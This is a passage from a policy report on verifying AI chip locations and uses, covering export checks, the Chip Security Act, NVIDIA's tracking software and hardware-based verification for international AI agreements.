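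Estimates of the cost have risen. IAPS first estimated that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the $2.4 billion that NVIDIA earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter.

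*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious about the benefits. It concludes that signal-based location checks are feasible, would generate leads and would make smuggling more expensive. But it also concludes that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET proposes that one body track where each chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the landmarks. Inspectors would follow up the leads in person.

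### Sending an inspector, a camera or a courier

Other checks don't need the chip's cooperation, but each has its own sources of error.

| Check | What a pass supports | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | The sampled machines were in the building that day | The owner had time to borrow machines or prepare replicas |
| Fixed cameras | Nothing moved within their view | The owner substitutes a synthetic video feed |
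| Video tour directed by an auditor | Staff showed live pictures of what the auditor asked to see | The pictures are live but come from another building |
| Return of chips chosen at random | The owner could get those chips to the collection point in time | The owner flies them back from elsewhere, or puts their labels on other chips |

An inspector also needs to know which chips a site should have. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's licence and export records add up past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. Certain approved data centres already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend those requirements to others. Inspectors should also test whether the machines work, because the Supermicro case involved replica servers, and check the credentials of the people who receive them.

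Avellar and Grunewald suggest fixed cameras with an identity certificate stored in the hardware, each placed in view of another camera that would record an owner tampering with it. Laser scanners could mark out a boundary around the equipment, as in some nuclear stores, so that a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. A video tour is cheaper to arrange. The auditor can tell staff to turn down a particular aisle or hold up a code, which makes recorded or generated video harder to use, though holding up a code only shows that the picture is live.

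Under a system of random returns, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. Meeting the deadline wouldn't prove that a chip was in the right country when the request arrived, since a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes only about four hours. The deadline would mainly force a smuggler to keep the chips within reach and fly them back without attracting attention. Returns would also be harder for newer systems, where removing one GPU may mean draining coolant and taking a whole tray out of its rack.

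Experts disagree about how well these methods work. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits, random returns and signal delay as highly effective, and both kinds of video as moderately effective. CSET considers signal delay more robust than returns by post, and recommends only signal delay and physical inspection. Neither ranking comes from a trial against people trying to cheat.

The immediate constraint is staffing at BIS. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close its resource gap. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

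### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering making some of these checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

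*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition of the term that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, one of which is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Locating chips by signal delay is another option, and Commerce would decide which options to require. Rehman, who writes as a non-specialist, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move equipment before the auditors arrived. She also considers a year too long. The one-year period is a maximum, and Commerce could write stricter audit rules, but the law would not require it to.

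The mechanism must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If a regulator accepted that signal delay was still unproven, it could accept inventory reports instead. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, the text doesn't allow Commerce to require a remote off switch or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area. A check that found a chip in the wrong place would therefore lead to an investigation while the chip kept running.

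The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, disputed this in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA representatives answered Foster's technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine.

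The two positions may be closer than they seem. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of signal-based location has already worked on the H100, so NVIDIA can probably build such a system. The association was right that nobody had tested one at scale, and Foster's account doesn't cover how well it would resist a determined smuggler. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to prove it has one before connecting.

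On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the act had changed little. She described the final version as requiring a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism, which would preserve the choice between the two. Negotiators had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to pass it, as they have every year for more than half a century.

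### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA has begun to require some customers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) introduced the tool in May, after announcing it the previous December, to help operators monitor and optimise large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The tool can also show where the GPUs are.

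The early version of NVIDIA's monitoring software was a poor defence against smuggling. Jacobs observes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to use it and that NVIDIA could not disable a chip found in the wrong country.

In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* links the change to smuggling through the region. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a large customer there, over suspected chip diversion, which Megaspeed denied. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's NVIDIA GPUs. This was the seller's own count, and the investigations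 continued.

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify behind closed doors in the House, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software is meant to let them show BIS the identity and location of their GPUs during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery. The number of GPUs covered was therefore about the same as the H200 allowance of ByteDance or Tencent alone.

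NVIDIA gave no timetable for requiring foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, described no penalties and didn't explain how an audit would establish location, according to TechRadar and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TecnoAndroid adds that the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation, which proves a chip's identity, only for the last two. For an H200, which is a Hopper chip, it would report readings without that proof, on a server whose owner controls the software. An honest neocloud could use the tool to show that it still has its chips, but a company set up to smuggle them could install it on a few servers and hide the rest, unless NVIDIA compared each customer's reports with its purchases.

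A chip can also be where it should be and still serve a forbidden user, because a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that BIS issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using NVIDIA's GPUs through overseas data centres. Location checks can't enforce such a rule, so auditors would have to examine how much computing each cloud provider supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald call this method novel and rate its effectiveness as medium.

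Finished AI models may also provide evidence. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Even if the finding is correct, the patterns would not show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in another country.

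## Whether a staged regime could verify AI accelerators and training clusters

The H200 rule checks a chip against a few performance figures and relies on promises about how the buyer will use it. An AI safety agreement between rival states would require verifying much more. The states might promise not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation, or to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Researchers have proposed ways to verify such promises, but nobody has built a complete system.

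### What the parties would need to know

The parties would have four main questions about the hardware. Pre-shipment checks can only partly answer the first three and can answer almost none of the last.

| Question | What checks before shipment can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators exist? | The number of new ones, if inspectors cover every factory | Older chips and undeclared factories |
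| Who holds them, and where? | The first owner and the declared destination | Whether the chips arrive and stay there |
| Do they contain the required safeguards? | The design, and the silicon of sampled chips | Later tampering and new firmware |
| What do the clusters compute? | Whether the equipment can record its own use | The use itself |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divides the task differently, into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that declarations about computing are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known clusters do no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Staged verification of hardware mostly helps with the search for hidden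 clusters, but it also helps to show that the instruments used in the other three checks are genuine.

The size of cluster that matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals. Four would ban training above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives these times:

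| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Inspectors would have to worry about a hundred missing chips under the strictest limit but could tolerate several thousand under the loosest.

### Reviewing the design and watching the factories

Before any chips were made, the parties to the regime would agree which chip models count as AI accelerators and which safeguards they must contain, such as a protected signing key. Reviewers would then examine the design and firmware, and inspectors would later compare finished chips with the approved versions.

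A whole accelerator is too complicated to review with much confidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a separate *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can sign statements such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train". Its design would be public, so rival states could study it without seeing the owner's models or code. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

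Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best protection, because signals that never leave the silicon are hard to alter. But they estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, the whole transition would have ended between late 2028 and early 2033. An add-on device could be ready sooner, but an owner might find it easier to detach.

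Baker and colleagues also see advantages in devices separate from the chip. They doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand attacks by a state, since chip companies put performance first and rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products. A separate device can be built for security alone, but it must infer what the chip is doing from the outside, so its results are less precise.

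Once production starts, inspectors would monitor the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, suggests starting with high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly. It would also track the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes these machines, only three companies make the memory, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. Even so, only three of the eight proposals they compare include inspections inside chip factories, while six would track production and seven would keep a register of where chips are.

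Inspectors counted missiles at the factory gate, but accelerators are too small for that, so inspectors would need access to the factories' accounts and stores. Packaging is probably the best place to count them, because a die and its memory become an accelerator there.

Suppose the memory companies deliver 30.6 million stacks in a year, and the packaging plants report 5 million accelerators with six stacks each. The accelerators account for 30 million stacks, which leaves 600,000, enough for another 100,000 accelerators. If the plants report scrapping 1 per cent of the memory, that explains about half the gap. Inspectors would have to count the scrap and watch its destruction, or a plant could report usable memory as scrap and build tens of thousands of undeclared accelerators with it.

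### From registration to release

After the final test at the packaging plant, each chip would be recorded in a register with its public key, model, production batch and owner. Baker and colleagues propose using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers to track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They consider registering every chip helpful but not strictly necessary, and suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt.

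Such an exemption could become a loophole. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes US rules of early 2025 that let a company in many countries buy up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Under that limit, a smuggler could collect 10,000 chips in a year through six shell companies, each of which can be set up for a few thousand dollars. Burga's proposed limit of 200 for companies in less trusted countries would raise the number of shell companies needed to 50. A register could make this harder by recording who controls each buyer and adding up purchases by buyers under the same control.

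The next checks take place during server and rack assembly. If the guarantee processor is an add-on, workers would fit it at this stage, which makes the server factory a critical checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne warn that a cheat could divert accelerators before they receive the device. An inspector would therefore have to test the finished servers and match the chips that entered the factory against those that left in sealed enclosures.

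A rack of accelerators would leave the factory only if its records were complete and its destination approved. The destination matters because the proposed treaty would gather accelerators into monitored facilities. If the accelerators need a licence to run, the maker can ship them locked, much as a microreactor would travel with its control elements bolted down. The verifier would unlock them only after the on-site checks.

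### Completing the checks on site

At the data centre, inspectors would challenge the chips' keys, commission the cluster, and install any cameras, power meters or network monitors that the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the nuclear practice of checking a building against its plans during construction, to find any hidden room for undeclared servers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think low-tech verification could begin immediately. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. This needs little new technology, but governments may refuse the extensive access it requires. Remote checks are less intrusive, but a state that extracted a chip's key could fake them.

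Once the cluster is running, the hardest thing to verify is what it computes, since a chip that passed every factory test can still train a forbidden model. One method is *compute accounting*, in which inspectors add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done. A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million, the other 300,000 could have supplied about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of the strictest limit, but three such months would exceed it.

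Inspectors could confirm the declared work by rerunning random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a jointly verified data centre for these reruns, along with special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. The difficulty is building computers that neither side can rig or use to steal secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from all data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor both sides trust. Inspectors would still need to analyse that evidence to determine whether the declaration was accurate and the work was permitted.

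The studies differ on how soon all this could work.

| Source | Available early | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspection of data centres | Most other methods, which need years of research; one flexHEG version could be designed and tested in under two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on data-centre computing, which a few years of serious effort could make verifiable |
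| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work | Checks using chips and attached devices, which states could probably evade today |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Checks on the location, user and use of exported chips, within about a year | Use in international agreements, which they suggest as a later application |

Scher and Thiergart are the most hopeful about an agreement that governments need very soon, because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues say that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today. Their standard for verification is harder to meet because they assume that states will want to protect military secrets and that developers can spread training across many small data centres. They estimate that verification could be possible in a few years if governments make a serious effort.

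### Finding missing chips among five million

Suppose the register lists 5 million accelerators and 10,000 of them, or 0.2 per cent, are no longer where they should be. An inspector who checks n chips at random, with a test that always recognises a missing one, needs

n ≈ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.002) ≈ 1,500

to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1,000 were missing, the inspector would need about 15,000 checks, and with 100 missing, about 148,000. Remote checks could cover every connected chip automatically, so the sample size matters most for visits.

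Inspecting many chips at a few sites is cheaper than inspecting one chip at each of 1,500 sites, but it can easily miss chips taken from a single site. If the chips are spread over 500 sites and all 10,000 missing ones came from the same place, an inspector who visits 50 sites at random has only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one, however many chips he tests at each. The inspector should draw a random sample of chips first and then go wherever they are supposed to be, or use remote checks to decide which sites to visit.

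Some chips in the sample would also fail to respond for innocent reasons. Among 1,500 chips, about three would be missing because of the diversion. If 1 per cent of the others were broken, switched off or in storage, another 15 would fail to respond. Investigating 18 cases is manageable, but only if owners must produce each chip or proof of its destruction.

### Chips that never entered the register

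As with a factory's list of units, random sampling from the register can't detect chips that were left off it. The accounts at the packaging plants would help keep new chips from going unregistered, but millions of accelerators already existed before any such register.

Koopmanschap and Barten use counts from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate how many chips might be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though most of those chips may belong to ordinary businesses.

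Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. The data centres that Epoch identified contained only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large, visible facilities. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case would alone have contained nearly 13,000 GPUs, if each GPU cost $40,000 including its share of the server.

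States would therefore have to declare their existing accelerators when an agreement began. Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, visit the declared sites and add the chips to the register. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge, but think inspectors could still trace many of them. An amnesty might persuade some owners of smuggled chips to declare them, though a state that planned to cheat would have no reason to use it.

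The remaining task is to search for hidden data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. In the test behind this estimate, a program that examined satellite images found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. None of these facilities was disguised. If an owner does disguise a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

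Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres. That is sound advice for chips not yet made, but it doesn't account for existing ones. The danger from hidden chips should shrink as they become too slow to compete with new ones, but Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. If the agreement itself slowed chip production, hidden chips would remain valuable for longer. Better training methods would also let a cheat do more with the same chips.

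*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that small secret data centres may escape monitoring, but argues that supervising the known ones is still worthwhile. A violator might develop a forbidden training method in secret but couldn't then use it on the monitored chips, which would probably include all the largest clusters. This is a weaker guarantee than preventing all forbidden training. It would be most useful if the compute limit were high enough that a small cluster would take many years to reach it.

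Undeclared chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible because of its size and complexity. According to the proposed treaty's commentary, China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips, so its factories would also have to be declared and monitored. If monitoring proved impossible, the treaty would instead ban the production of new AI chips, but inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they made only other kinds of chip. Another risk raised in the commentary is that a country could join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

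### Looking for functions nobody declared

A registered chip at the right address could still contain an undeclared circuit that leaks data or switches off a safeguard. Performance tests are unlikely to find it if it stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. Inspectors instead have to compare the chip with its design:

1. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope.
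2. Software compares the images with the layout that the designer sent to the factory.
3. Reviewers check that this layout matches the circuit described in the design files.
4. They then examine the circuit itself for harmful functions.

Methods for comparing chip images with the layout have improved. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of four chips made with 90 to 28 nanometre processes. An earlier team had imitated sabotage by replacing some of the small standard circuits, called cells, with different ones. The new method found every replacement and raised fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips.

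But the researchers also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look practically identical in such images. They used these pairs to design a backdoor that the same inspection could not have detected in a small processor. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, the finest process they studied. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips with a much finer process, which it calls 4 nanometres, so success on the older chips is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an H200. Designers can avoid the confusable cells with little overhead, and reviewers could require this before approving a design.

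Imaging also destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer. A chip with 100 layers would then use up 100 copies, or $3 million in finished H100s at $30,000 each. Taking unpackaged dies from the factory would be cheaper. A few samples would be enough to detect cheating if every die had been altered, but the laboratory would have to destroy many more if only a small number had been.

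Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design is honest and that someone altered it on the way to the factory or inside it. In a dispute between states, the designer may be the suspect, as NVIDIA was when China questioned it about possible backdoors in the H20 in 2025. Comparing an H20 with NVIDIA's own layout could not have revealed a backdoor that NVIDIA had designed, because it would appear in both. China would have needed the design files, the firmware source code and time for its own experts to study them. Even then, failing to find a backdoor would not have proved that none existed.

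The buyer and the seller's government may also disagree about what counts as a backdoor. A location check or an operating licence protects the United States against smuggling, but to a Chinese buyer it is a way for a foreign power to track or disable the equipment. Documenting the function in the design would at least let the buyer decide whether to accept it.

Firmware is easier to inspect than silicon but also easier to change. Reviewers can read the source code, compile it themselves and compare the result with the chip's attestation. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware could misreport its own contents. To check the first program that runs when the chip starts, a laboratory may therefore have to read the memory cells directly.

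New firmware can be installed at any time after delivery, so the parties also need to control who may approve updates. The manufacturer normally signs them, but the parties could give this power to the verifier or require more than one signature. The chip could also refuse to return to an older version with known flaws. These controls stop ordinary software attacks, but someone with physical access to the chip may be able to bypass the signature check by disturbing the power supply. Later inspections would therefore have to check for physical tampering as well as request an attestation.

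### Accelerators that need a licence to run

A licence-locked accelerator runs at full speed only while it has a valid permit, which the verifier signs and the chip checks with a key stored inside it. The permit can cover a period of time or a number of operations. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another. With *offline licensing*, someone can carry the new permit to the data centre as a file, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. Petrie and colleagues suggest a related design in which a guarantee processor blocks its AI chip unless the processor receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months.

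This makes theft less useful, because a missing chip eventually stops working even if nobody finds it. But at the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 missing H100s could do 3 × 10²⁵ operations before their three-month permits expired, about thirty times the strictest limit of 10²⁴. To keep their total below that limit, each permit could cover no more than 10²⁰ operations, or about three days of work. For 5 million chips, the verifier would then have to renew 1.7 million permits a day. Computers could manage that, but a short failure at the licensing office could halt data centres around the world.

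The lock could also reduce delays before shipment. A factory could ship a batch while the laboratory was still imaging the sampled dies. If the verifier found a problem, it could withhold the permits without first having the equipment shipped back.

Whoever signs the permits could shut down a rival's data centres by refusing to sign. Chips could instead require signatures from any two of three bodies, such as one from each rival and one from a neutral organisation, so that neither rival could unlock or disable them alone. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a state issues its own permits from a small set of chips that the verifier monitors. The verifier would know about every permit but couldn't refuse one.

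A licence lock doesn't stop a licensed owner from misusing a chip unless renewal depends on evidence of how the owner used it. It also doesn't cover older chips without the feature or accelerators made outside the agreement. Some existing chips might get the lock through a manufacturer's firmware update, but their security may be too weak. Burga supports renewable licences for exports to allied and neutral countries but says they would not make exports to China or Russia safe, because a determined state might break the lock. A treaty with China would face that risk from the start, so locked chips would still need inspections.

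### Secrets, costs and one country's hold on the supply chain

Companies will object that inspectors could steal their designs. Public verification devices would help, since reviewers could study those devices closely and treat the AI chip more as a sealed box. Reviewers could examine any parts they must see in a secure room from which only an agreed result may leave. Baker and colleagues add that much of the leading chip designs has reportedly already been stolen, which may limit the damage from further disclosure, though this might not reassure companies such as NVIDIA. Searching for deliberate backdoors would also require closer inspection than a secure room with a yes-or-no answer allows.

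Cost depends mainly on whether the parties can use existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne guess that the industry might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily and 5 per cent to satisfy regulations. On a $30,000 chip, 5 per cent is $1,500, or $7.5 billion for 5 million chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would cost $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s if existing accelerators proved too insecure. The expense of replacement is a good reason to put safeguards into new chips before an agreement needs them, and to try add-on devices before replacing old chips.

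The concentrated supply chain makes monitoring practical but unequal. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, because it leaves fewer factories to watch and makes new chips easier to track. It recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into places likely to accept future verification. The Chinese government may see this policy as a way to keep China dependent on chips that the United States can withhold.

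The United States could answer this objection by accepting the same checks on its own accelerators. Chinese experts would need some assurance about NVIDIA's designs and TSMC's factories, and American experts would need the same about Chinese designs and factories. That could be harder to arrange than the inspections at Votkinsk and Magna, because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, where any official Chinese presence would be extremely contentious. A neutral inspectorate might be more acceptable, although both sides would still have to trust its staff and instruments. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such legal and political obstacles, but say they may defeat a regime before the technical limits do.

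Waiting for better technology could reduce the inequality but make monitoring harder. As China builds its own chip industry, it depends less on American approval, and inspectors have more factories to cover. Export bans may speed up the industry's growth by giving Chinese companies a protected market. An agreement made while a few companies still dominate production would be easier to verify, but China would have less reason to sign it without a guaranteed supply of chips in return.
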